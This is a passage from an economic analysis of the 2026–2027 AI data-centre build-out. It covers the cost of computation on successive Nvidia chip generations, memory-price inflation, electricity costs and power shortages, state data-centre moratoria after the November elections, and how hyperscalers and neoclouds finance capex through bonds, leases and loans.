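| Peak speed, moving from FP8 to FP4 | 3.25 times | 61% lower |
| DeepSeek R1 tokens, up to 100 per second per user | 2 times | 37% lower |
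| DeepSeek R1 tokens, 200 per second per user | 4 times | 69% lower |

By the first measure, computation became more expensive. But the scores in that row may not be comparable. Nvidia's chips have a mode called sparsity, which skips half of the numbers and doubles the speed. Ibarra and colleagues point out that nobody used the version in earlier generations, because developers would have had to retrain their models. If Morgan Stanley's score for GB300 includes that doubling and its score for Vera Rubin doesn't, GB300's ordinary score would be 3.0. Vera Rubin would then do 2.3 times as much FP8 work per gigawatt, and each unit of that work would cost 45% less. Something like this seems likely, because Ibarra and colleagues also report that the circuits that do most of Vera Rubin's arithmetic are twice as fast in FP8 as the previous generation's, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of only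 13% per watt.

The second row has the opposite problem, because much of its gain comes from switching to a less precise format. A company that already uses FP4 on its GB300 chips would gain less.

The token measurements are the best guide for companies that run models. Ibarra and colleagues also made their own estimate of the cost of owning each processor, including electricity and the building: $1.84 an hour for GB200, $2.36 for GB300 and $3.57 for Vera Rubin. A Vera Rubin processor costs almost twice as much per hour as a GB200, yet its tokens were about a third cheaper at speeds of up to 100 per second, and two-thirds cheaper at 200. These results are close to those in the table, which use different cost estimates. The test used a single older model and short conversations. Larger models should benefit more from Vera Rubin's extra memory speed, and training could benefit more or less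 than running either size of model.

Software also made the older racks cheaper to use. At 200 tokens per second, a token on Vera Rubin cost about a fifth as much as on GB200 running its 2025 software, but about a third as much as on GB200 in July 2026. The cost of a token on GB200 had therefore fallen by about 40% in roughly a year.

Over a longer period, the price of computation has fallen much faster than the price of chips has risen. Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. To compare number formats, it multiplied operations per second by the number of bits, so an eight-bit operation counts as two four-bit ones. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after adjusting for general inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which cut the cost of an operation by about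 a third each year. Performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The GB300 delivered 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200.

Epoch's data end just before the price increases of 2026. They also record only one price for most chips, so a later increase in the price of the same chip would not appear. Without adjusting for inflation, performance per dollar grew 45% a year. If chips had become 20% more expensive than this trend assumes, as in Morgan Stanley's July estimate for GPU costs, a dollar would still have bought about 21% more performance than a year earlier. Prices would have to rise 45% above trend in a single year to cancel the improvement.

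The cost of an operation also depends on how long the chips last. Epoch AI estimated that owning and running a one-gigawatt GB200 data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year. The annual cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. That reduction of nearly half is larger than the whole increase from GB200 to Vera Rubin. Rising chip rents make it worthwhile to keep old chips longer, so for owners who already have chips, higher rents offset some of the higher purchase price of new ones.

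### Removing the price rise from capex

Economists convert spending into quantities by dividing out the change in price, which they call deflating it. For data centres, the calculation has two steps, in which each growth figure is a multiple of the previous year:

growth in gigawatts = growth in spending ÷ growth in cost per gigawatt

growth in computation = growth in gigawatts × growth in operations per gigawatt

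If capex rises by 37.5%, as in Morgan Stanley's May forecasts for 2027, and a gigawatt becomes 15% more expensive, the money would buy about 20% more gigawatts (1.375 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.20). Almost half of the extra spending would go on higher prices. How much more computation the extra spending would buy depends on why the price rose.

| Why a gigawatt costs more | Increase in cost | New gigawatts | Computation in new sites |
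|---|---|---|---|
| Same chips at a higher price | 15% | +20% | +20% |
| All builders move from GB300 to Vera Rubin, with twice the work per gigawatt | 26% | +9% | +119% |
| The same move, with only 13% more work per gigawatt | 26% | +9% | +24% |
| Same chips at a much higher price | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |

Gigawatts grow more slowly in the second row than in the first, which would make it look like the weaker year if we counted only gigawatts, but the new sites can do more than twice as much computing as the previous year's. The real result for 2027 will probably be somewhere between the rows, since builders will install a mixture of chips and pay more for some of them. These percentages apply only to new sites. The industry's total capacity grows whenever companies add more than they retire, even if they add no more than the year before.

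*KI-Ausbau 2027* shows why the first step matters. Morgan Stanley expects the AI data centres opening in 2027 to have cost $1.88 trillion, almost three times as much as those that opened in 2025. The article attributes the increase mostly to more expensive technology. But if every site used GB200 in 2025 and Vera Rubin in 2027, the cost per gigawatt would rise by only 40%, and the number of gigawatts would have to roughly double to account for the rest. Price would contribute as much as quantity if the 2025 sites had averaged about $29 billion per gigawatt. That is possible if many of them used older chips, but even then higher prices would explain only half of the growth.

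At $49 billion per gigawatt, $1.88 trillion pays for about 38 gigawatts, and at $39 billion it pays for about 48. Goldman Sachs expects about 35 gigawatts. The $1.88 trillion also differs from what companies will spend in 2027, because it includes money they spent in earlier years on sites that open that year. To deflate one year's capex accurately, an analyst would have to use the prices companies agreed to when they placed their orders, and count only spending on data centres.

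### Better chips, inflation and suppliers' profits

The simplest way to separate improvement from inflation is to follow the price of one unchanged product. If the same rack costs more this year than last, the increase is inflation for the buyer. *NVIDIA's Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (TrendForce, August 2026) describes such a case. Nvidia reportedly plans to charge over 15% more in early 2027 for its Vera Rubin servers and its Grace Blackwell servers, which include the GB200 and GB300. Buyers will get no additional computation for that money. Most price increases for switchgear, copper and ordinary DRAM are also inflation in this sense.

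The higher price of a new generation of hardware reflects both improvement and inflation. A Vera Rubin rack costs $3.8 million more than a GB300 rack, partly because its processors are faster and partly because memory is far more expensive than it was in 2025. Memory accounts for about $1.6 million of the difference. If all of that $1.6 million were inflation, the Vera Rubin rack would have cost about $6.2 million at the older memory prices, still about 55% more than a GB300 rack, for two to four times the output per megawatt on DeepSeek R1.

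Quality can also fall without any change in price. TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* reports that suppliers could meet only about 60% of Nvidia's need for low-power DRAM, the memory its central processors use. Nvidia responded by putting less of it on each memory module for Vera Rubin. If Nvidia charges the same for those servers, buyers get a slightly worse machine, and an index of server prices would not show the difference.

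Some of the inflation reflects higher production costs, and some is extra profit for suppliers. SK Hynix earned an operating margin of 76%, according to Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, so its costs were 24 cents per dollar of sales. At a more ordinary margin of 30%, it could have sold the same products for about 34 cents, so about two-thirds of what customers paid was extra profit. Higher wages for electricians, by contrast, raise the builder's costs without giving anyone an unusual profit.

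A builder pays the same either way, but an increase that comes from suppliers' margins is likely to be shorter-lived, because high margins encourage suppliers to build factories and buyers to look for alternatives. A buyer who avoids a margin can get more computation for the same money. By Epoch's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as GB300, partly because its price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners.

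In its main forecast, TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, as new factories increase supply and growth in server shipments slows, according to UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*. In its pessimistic case for suppliers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027 because server makers and neoclouds cut their orders. If memory prices halved, a Vera Rubin site would cost about $4 billion, or 8%, less per gigawatt, with no loss of computing power. A builder that expects cheaper memory has a reason to delay some purchases until 2028, though it would give up a year or more of rent by waiting.

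## How far do electricity costs, power shortages and permits hold construction back?

The cost per gigawatt covers building and equipping a data centre, but not the electricity its owner must buy every year afterwards. The owner also needs a grid connection or a generator, so a company that can easily afford its power bill may still wait years for the power.

### Electricity's share of the cost

A one-gigawatt site that runs at full power all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $0.7 billion at $80 per megawatt-hour. If the site cost $49 billion, Morgan Stanley's estimate for Nvidia's newest chips, writing it off evenly over six years costs about $8.2 billion a year. Electricity is then about 8% of the combined annual cost of $8.9 billion, so doubling its price would raise that cost by about 8%.

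The calculation leaves several things out. Goldman Sachs assumes that data centres use about 70% of their capacity, according to the American Public Power Association. At that rate, the electricity bill would fall to $0.5 billion. If the $49 billion instead pays for a full gigawatt of servers, cooling adds about 30% to electricity use and the bill rises to $0.9 billion. Buildings and power equipment also last much longer than six years. Writing off $17.5 billion of the cost over 25 years would lower the yearly charge to about $6 billion. Combined with the $0.9 billion bill, this would raise electricity's share to 13%. Including interest, staff and repairs would lower that share.

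Large customers in Texas pay somewhat less than $80 per megawatt-hour. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, by the advocacy group Life:Powered, reports that Texas households paid 16.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, more than two and a half times the industrial price, which puts the industrial price below about $67 per megawatt-hour. Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* reports that American electricity prices have risen roughly 10% since early 2024, so the industrial price might now be $73, or $0.64 billion a year for a gigawatt. Even at the Texas household price, electricity would be only 15% of the yearly cost.

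Prices have risen faster in PJM, the wholesale market covering the mid-Atlantic states. The Berkeley energy economist Severin Borenstein estimated that concentrated new demand had added 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour to retail prices there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026). A one-gigawatt data centre that paid the full increase would spend $175 million to $260 million more a year, only 2% to 3% of its total cost. But retail customers' prices rose 10% to 20%, which helps explain why data centres became an election issue.

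New data centres don't always make electricity more expensive for everyone else. Webster and Willey (2026), in *Powering AI*, found that in states where demand grew quickly over the previous five years, inflation-adjusted prices had generally fallen or risen less than in states where demand was flat. A grid with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales, while one without it has to run costlier plants or buy from the wholesale market. Kumari reports in *AI is getting cheaper to run* that Dominion, Virginia's main utility, expects its fuel costs to reach $4.35 billion in the period to June 2027, 88% more than in 2021.

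### Waiting for a connection

Delay can cost a builder much more than expensive electricity. If a finished $49 billion site with a six-year life stands idle for a month, its owner loses about $0.7 billion of that investment, as much as the site's electricity costs in a year. This is the worst case, because a company that expects a delay can order its chips later.

The grid is the main cause of these waits. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it to them. The median wait for a new power plant to join the grid rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*, reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that data centres in some regions already wait five to seven years for a connection, while building one takes two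 or three years.

The queues also exaggerate demand. Borenstein said that developers file duplicate requests with several utilities and plan to build wherever power comes first. In Texas, companies have asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state grid's record peak. The grid operator, ERCOT, sorted the requests in September, putting 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluding 302 gigawatts from its first group study, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. After the utility company Exelon introduced stricter rules for applicants, the data-centre demand it expected fell by 40%, according to Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026).

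### Morgan Stanley's 32-gigawatt gap

In the autumn of 2026, Morgan Stanley estimated that American data-centre developers would be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, about 34% of what they need. Its analysts start with the power that developers' plans require, then subtract what the grid can provide in the usual way and what developers could get faster by other means. In the November 2025 version, the faster sources were gas turbines (15 to 20 gigawatts), fuel cells (5 to 8) and nuclear plants (5 to 15), according to 陳's *AI淘金熱遇缺電瓶頸！大摩預警*.

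Some published figures come from before that last subtraction and some from after it, so they are easy to confuse.

| Published | Shortfall through 2028 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 44 GW | United States, before faster sources |
| November 2025 | about 13 GW, a fifth of need | United States, after faster sources |
| February 2026 | about 49 GW, from demand of 74 GW | United States, probably before faster sources |
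| August 2026 | 38 GW | United States, before faster sources |
| September and October 2026 | 32 GW, 34% of need | United States, after faster sources |
| Late October 2026 | 38 GW, raised from 33 GW | World, after faster sources |

The November figures come from Liberal.gr's *Η έκρηξη των data centers στις ΗΠΑ θέτει σε δοκιμασία το ηλεκτρικό*, the February figures from Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026) and the August figure from Lichtenberg. CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain* dates the 32-gigawatt estimate to September, and the world figure comes from the German article *Bloom Energy-Aktie vorn*.

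Between the two American estimates that count faster power sources, the gap grew from 13 to 32 gigawatts in under a year. The percentages imply that developers' needs grew from about 65 to 94 gigawatts, while the power available to them grew from about 52 to 62. If both estimates cover roughly the same years, Morgan Stanley had become more optimistic about supply, and the gap widened because developers planned to use much more power. The bank expects the gap to keep growing, to 68 gigawatts in 2029 according to the Indian news agency ANI, or about 72 according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).

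Morgan Stanley's estimate of actual delay is much smaller. After the November elections, it estimated that about five gigawatts of capacity planned for 2028 would open in 2029 instead. The 32 gigawatts measure how much more power developers would need for everything they want to build, including plans that may never become projects with opening dates.

Other forecasters are more optimistic about how much will open. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects net additions of 33.8 gigawatts in the top 20 states in 2027 and 62.2 gigawatts in the United States in 2028, a total of 96 gigawatts. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) implies about 72 gigawatts for the same two years. Morgan Stanley's figures imply that developers will have about 62 gigawatts of power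 over three years.

Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. Estimates of American data centres' power demand in 2025 include 31 gigawatts (Goldman Sachs), almost 50 (BloombergNEF, as reported by Utility Dive) and 64 (S&P Global, including cryptocurrency mining). But SemiAnalysis's forecast also requires the country to add capacity far faster than in 2025, when it added 8.5 gigawatts. In May, Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) predicted that only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years would open on time. Rystad's forecast of 121 gigawatts for 2027 to 2030, out of 300 that developers have announced, seems a safer guide than the announcements.

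### Gas on site and data centres abroad

Developers who can't wait for the grid are buying their own generators. About half of the capacity planned in Texas will produce at least some of its own power, according to Rystad. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbine generators. If on-site power costs $160 per megawatt-hour, twice the price assumed above, using it for three years while waiting for a connection would cost an extra $2.1 billion per gigawatt. Leaving a finished site idle for three months would cost about as much, so even very expensive power would be worth buying if it arrived a year sooner.

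BloombergNEF expects most on-site gas plants to be used only until the grid connection arrives, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. Some customers are committing for much longer. In October, Solaris, which runs gas turbines at its customers' sites, signed a 15-year contract for about 900 megawatts. Its customers avoid the wait for a grid connection but have to wait for turbines instead. They are also exposed to the price of gas, which has risen because of war in the Middle East. Borenstein argued that the equipment for new generating capacity was not available on the scale required.

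Building abroad offers limited relief from America's power shortage. ANI's *Morgan Stanley cuts US global computing share forecast to 55 pc* reports that the bank cut its estimate of America's share of the world's computing capacity from 60% to 55% in October. Other changes to the forecast offset the cut, so the estimated American power gap did not shrink. Nvidia plans two gigawatts in Australia by 2027, and Morgan Stanley expects 14 gigawatts of American hyperscalers' demand to move to Asia by 2030. The bank already counted that move when it estimated the gap, and thinks moving more would require power sources such as coal. Europe has its own power constraints and slow planning approvals, and the Middle East is politically unstable.

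India had only about 1.5 gigawatts of data centres in 2025, but Kumari reports that its government expects them to need another 26.3 gigawatts by 2031–32.

### Texas and the November elections

Texas has more planned data-centre capacity than any other state. On 3 August 2026, its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres waiting to join the grid and stopped new connections until regulators completed it, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, postponed its first group study and paused approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* reported that on 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. That also blocked many sites with their own generators, which need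 air permits.

The environmental regulator resumed issuing permits on 16 November, and SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause on grid connections still appeared to be in force at the end of November. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the state's utility commission on 17 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

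By then Abbott had lost the 3 November election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, by 57% to 41%. She had promised a moratorium on data centres until Texas passes stricter laws, and she takes office on 19 January. Republicans still hold the state Senate, so those laws will require a deal between the parties.

Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause on data centres. These states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41% of the American total (Thomas, 2026, *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*). New York imposed a statewide moratorium in July, and Oregon has stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits until July 2027. In Ohio and Georgia, Democrats who had promised pauses won the governorships from Republicans. Local voters sided with the industry on only one of 41 data-centre measures in ten states (Free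 Press Journal, *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*). A later count put the number of approved restrictions at 44 (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*).

These totals greatly overstate the likely delay, because they include projects that already have permits and projects that nobody will build. Barkin and colleagues estimated in September that local restrictions covered about 20 gigawatts but would delay only 1.5. Rystad estimates that a Texas moratorium would delay about 3 gigawatts if it lasted until September 2027, and more than 10 if it lasted a year longer. Rystad thinks slow construction will delay far more, pushing nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past the planned year.

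In *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election*, Doan, Ford and Eckhouse report a more pessimistic view from Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research. He estimated that Hinojosa's win put about 13 gigawatts of capacity at risk, and that projects with power but no environmental permit would slip by 12 to 18 months. Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2028, so a long freeze there would noticeably reduce the national total. It would have little effect on 2027, because about three-quarters of the sites expected that year are already under construction.

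Utility commissions are making more permanent changes to the terms of construction. Virginia will require 14-year commitments for contracts signed from January, with collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. For a gigawatt site, that is at most $1.5 billion, or about 3% of the site's cost, and the developer gets it back if it fulfils the contract. Microsoft or Google could easily provide the collateral, but a speculative developer without a tenant might not be able to. The rule may therefore remove weak projects from the queue without stopping many that would have opened.

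States are also reconsidering their tax breaks. Ohio's have reached $1.6 billion, and its governor-elect, Amy Acton, has promised to recover some of the money. Texas lawmakers have proposed ending theirs. Companies can still build after such changes if they pay more, whereas a moratorium stops any company without the necessary permit from building. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected new Texas rules on grid costs, water and taxes to raise costs more than they restrict construction.

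### When more money buys little more capacity

If suppliers can't expand quickly, buyers who spend more mostly bid up prices. The price elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage increase in the quantity supplied for each 1% rise in price. A simple supply curve is Q = B × P^s, where B represents supply conditions. Spending is P × Q, which gives, with each growth figure as a multiple of its earlier level:

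growth in quantity = (growth in spending)^(s ÷ (1 + s))

The table shows what happens if spending doubles and supply conditions stay the same.

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in price | Rise in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 68% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 7% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The buyers' price elasticity does not appear in the formula. It affects how much they spend, but not how much capacity a given amount of spending buys. Suppose they want 50% more capacity at the old price, but suppliers can't provide any more. The price must rise until buyers want only what is available. It rises by 31% if their elasticity is 1.5, and by 125% if they are less price-sensitive, with an elasticity of 0.5. They get the same capacity in both cases.

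Supply was fairly elastic in 2026. By a rough estimate, the four largest builders spent 78% more at prices 15% higher, which implies an elasticity of about 3. That is probably too high, because some of the new supply came from factories planned before prices rose. For sites due to open in 2027, the elasticity must be much lower, since nobody can plan, permit and connect a large campus in a year. Over five years it should be higher again, as utilities add lines and manufacturers add factories.

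Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells for on-site power, shows how supply can respond. Its revenue rose 138% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its operating margin rose from 1.5% to 18.2%. If its cost per unit stayed the same, it sold about twice as much at prices about 20% higher. Its unit costs probably fell as it grew, in which case the price increase was smaller. Most of the extra spending bought more fuel cells, and the rest became profit.

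Grid connections are harder to add, so more of the gain goes to whoever already has one. Four of the six companies that Morgan Stanley expects to profit most from the power shortage began as Bitcoin miners. AI companies now want to rent their sites, which already had access to electricity.

Shortages may also raise spending before they reduce it. In *Data Centers' Political Battle*, Salvatore (2026) shared her colleague Brian Nowak's view that hyperscalers might start projects early. If they all do, they will compete for the same turbines, transformers and electricians, and capital expenditure could rise quickly while adding little capacity in the first few years.

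A builder with a fixed amount of power can still get more compute by installing more efficient chips, such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin, so a power shortage limits computation less than it limits gigawatts. The shortage also makes inefficient chips less attractive, because they use power that more efficient ones could use.

Morgan Stanley warned in October that manufacturers were making more chips than data centres had room for, so buyers might delay deliveries or cancel orders. It thought Nvidia's and Broadcom's 2027 forecasts were safe, but saw more risk for makers of memory and optical parts. A long enough power shortage could therefore lower memory prices while raising the price of sites that have power.

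## Can the spending be financed as it grows?

In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest hyperscalers spent more on capex than their businesses generated in cash, for the first time in data going back to 2011. Murugaboopathy (2026) reports in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* that their combined capex doubled to $556.9 billion, while their operating cash flow, the cash a business produces before it pays for long-lived assets, rose 29% to $542.9 billion. Their combined free cash flow, the difference between the two, fell from $143.5 billion to -$14 billion. ICICI Bank's forecast that capex would take up 90% of the five companies' operating cash flow in 2026 now looks too low.

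The table gives third-quarter figures in billions of dollars, from Amazon (2026), Murugaboopathy, ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* and Meta. Oracle's row covers the year to May 2026 and comes from Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026).

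| Company | Revenue | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 201.9 | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | 38% |
| Alphabet | 127.6 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 40% |
| Microsoft | 92.3 | – | 45.2 | +18.6 | 49% |
| Meta | 64.6 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 54% |
| Oracle (year) | – | 32.0 | 55.7 | −23.7 | – |

Amazon's capex is net of proceeds from sales and incentives, so it is slightly lower than Fitzgerald's figure. Microsoft's capex includes some leased equipment that it pays for over time, so adding capex to free cash flow doesn't give its operating cash flow. Microsoft spent a larger share of its revenue than Amazon and still had cash left over, because selling software produces more cash per dollar of sales than running shops and warehouses. Amazon's operations generated 21 cents of cash per dollar of revenue, compared with 51 cents at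 Meta.

Over the nine months, the five companies' capex was about $280 billion higher than in the same period of 2025, and growth in operating cash flow covered about $122 billion of that. They saved another $65 billion on payments to shareholders, mainly by buying back less of their own stock. The remaining $92 billion or so came from outside investors or from cash that the companies would otherwise have kept. They can't save much more on buybacks, which had already fallen to $13.6 billion.

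### Bonds, leases and loans on chips

A company that needs computing capacity has three basic options, as Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst, explained in Morgan Stanley's *AI's $3 Trillion Question* (2026). It can build a data centre and fill it with chips, lease the building and buy the chips, or rent both. The large companies spend their own cash mainly on chips, and pay for buildings partly in cash and partly through leases.

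Their ordinary bonds are unsecured, meaning the company promises to repay from its general income and pledges no particular asset. In the third quarter, Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of unsecured debt and raised $12.4 billion by selling new shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

Leases are harder to see in the accounts. A hyperscaler agrees to rent a data centre for many years, which lets the developer borrow the money to build it. Morgan Stanley treats this as equivalent to buying the building with debt, but Zhang reports that companies leave the leases out of their capex. By October 2026, the hyperscalers had signed more than $1.1 trillion of leases that had not yet started, up from about $600 billion in March. Oracle relies on leases most, and Morgan Stanley expects it to add $57 billion of them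 in 2027, ahead of Microsoft with $45 billion.

Some companies put a site into a special-purpose company, which exists only to own it, as Meta did in 2025 with its Louisiana data centre. The investment firm Blue Owl took 80% and Meta kept 20%, so the $30 billion project stayed off Meta's balance sheet, according to *Debt financing in AI is a signal tech's bull market* (Edwards, 2025). Once a data centre is finished and has a tenant, its owner can also securitise it by selling bonds that pay investors out of the rent. The proceeds can repay the construction loan and help fund another site.

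Chips can serve as security for a loan too. They lose value much faster than buildings and start earning sooner, so lenders and borrowers tend to agree on shorter loans. Morgan Stanley expects borrowing in 2027 to shift towards shorter terms for this reason.

*KI-Ausbau 2027* gives the bank's forecast of the main kinds of debt in that year.

| Source of money in 2027 | Amount | Change from 2026 |
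|---|---|---|
| Unsecured bonds of financially strong hyperscalers | $350bn | +32% |
| Bonds of weaker companies | $60bn | – |
| Secured construction loans | $60bn | −25% |
| Securitised data centres | $35bn | +40% |
| Total | $505bn | |

The $505 billion would cover about 30% of the $1.70 trillion that Morgan Stanley expects companies to commit to AI investment and leases in 2027. Leases make up about $195 billion of that total. Operating cash flow could supply roughly another $900 billion. The five hyperscalers generated about $420 billion in the first nine months of 2025, an annual rate of $560 billion, and Khaleej Times reports that analysts expected the annual figure to be $340 billion higher in 2027. That leaves about $100 billion, plus whatever the companies pay in dividends, to raise through chip loans, share sales and customers' deposits.

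So the companies can finance their 2027 plan if their cash flow is as high as expected. If it were 10% lower, they would need another $90 billion in outside financing, nearly a fifth more than all the debt in the table.

Other banks expect more borrowing, partly because they count more kinds of it. Bank of America forecasts $685 billion of AI-related debt in 2027, and Goldman Sachs forecasts $440 billion from hyperscalers and $300 billion for individual projects, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. Saxena reports a projection that the four largest hyperscalers will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than they generate. That total is probably too low, because the companies' guidance for 2026 and Fitzgerald's estimate for 2027 already add up to more than $1.7 trillion.

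### What a higher interest rate adds to the cost

Andrew Sheets inferred that AI companies would borrow at almost any rate because they kept issuing debt as it became more expensive. Between the end of 2025 and October 2026, yields on the hyperscalers' ten-year bonds rose by 1 to 1.8 percentage points, according to Zhang, and the companies issued about $255 billion of unsecured bonds. A very price-conscious company might have done the same, because interest is a small part of what a data centre costs. If a company borrows the full cost and repays it in equal yearly instalments, each instalment is:

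yearly instalment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. The table compares a $49 billion data centre that must pay for itself in six years with an equally expensive asset that lasts 30 years, such as a power plant.

| Interest rate | Instalment over 6 years | Instalment over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9.7bn | $3.2bn |
| 6.5% | $10.1bn (+5%) | $3.8bn (+18%) |
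| 16% | $13.3bn (+38%) | $7.9bn (+149%) |

A rise in the interest rate from 5% to 6.5% adds 5% to the yearly cost of the data centre, because most of each instalment repays the $49 billion principal. Builders with a price elasticity of 1.5 would respond by buying about 7% less capacity. That reduction would be invisible in a year when the four largest builders' purchases grew by about 55%. A further quarter-point rise would add less than 1% to the yearly cost.

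The strongest companies can also easily afford the interest. Amazon's quarterly interest expense more than tripled in a year to $1.7 billion, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026), but that was only 6% of its operating income. Morgan Stanley estimates that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft together earn about 31 times their interest bill. If they issued another $400 billion of bonds in 2027, they would still earn about 12 times their new, larger bill.

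For these four companies, Sheets is about right that borrowing costs hardly affect the build-out. But the reason is mostly arithmetic and would apply to any profitable company buying equipment that wears out in six years. We can infer little from it about how the same companies would respond if the equipment became 50% more expensive.

### Borrowers who do feel the cost

CoreWeave had about $47 billion of debt when it reported its third-quarter results on 10 November. Its net interest expense for the quarter was $846 million, four times its operating income, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). At that rate, a year's interest would be about 7% of the debt. New unsecured borrowing would cost more than twice as much, since the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 rose above 16% in November. Nitin Agrawal, the company's finance chief, ruled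 out issuing more unsecured debt through the parent company before 2028 at such yields.

That is a strong response to price, but only in the market for one kind of debt. CoreWeave raised the bottom of its 2026 capex range from $35 billion to $37 billion, as reported in RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026), and looked for cheaper financing. CoreWeave (2026) expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and it can still take out loans secured on customers' contracts. It also passed on some of its costs by raising all its prices by 25% in July and a further 10% before the end of September, a total increase of 37.5%, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Investors were worried about its debts even though its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said it could sell all its capacity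 immediately to waiting buyers.

Credit default swaps give a rough measure of that worry. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt for five years cost about $1.1 million a year in November, compared with $298,000 for Oracle's and $139,000 for Nvidia's. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, CoreWeave's fee implies an 18% chance of default each year and about 60% over five years. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* reports the same five-year figure from ICE Data Services. The true chances are probably lower, because the same method gives Nvidia, one of the most profitable companies in the world, an 11% chance of default within five years. Much of the fee must therefore be a reward for taking on risk.

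Shareholders became less willing to provide money too. CoreWeave's shares closed at $48.73 on 10 November, 65% below their May peak of $137.98, though they jumped nearly 20% the next day. Nebius's shares later traded at $77.81, 74% below the year's high, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nebius Stock Plunges 11% Toward 52-Week Low* (2026). The lower price matters especially for Nebius because it has raised much of its money by selling shares and bonds that convert into shares. To raise $10 billion, it would have had to sell 33 million shares at the high and about 129 million at the lower price. It nevertheless kept its 2027 capex guidance at $40 billion to $45 billion, more than ten times its expected 2026 revenue.

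Oracle, which is much larger than either, has promised to limit its borrowing. In October it said it would raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing through its 2030 financial year and that its capex would fall in the 2029 financial year, according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. Its shares rose by over 8%. CNA's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026) reports that Oracle had $638 billion of contracted revenue in June but expected only 12% of it to arrive within a year. Oracle has to pay for the data centres before most of that revenue arrives. Morgan Stanley estimates that Oracle and SpaceX earn about four times their interest bill and would earn only 1.8 times if they issued another $120 billion of bonds.

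SpaceX still plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report. Morgan Stanley's forecast includes only $60 billion of bonds from all the weaker companies combined, so SpaceX would have to raise most of the money elsewhere. Its plan looks like one of the most likely to shrink if investors become more cautious.

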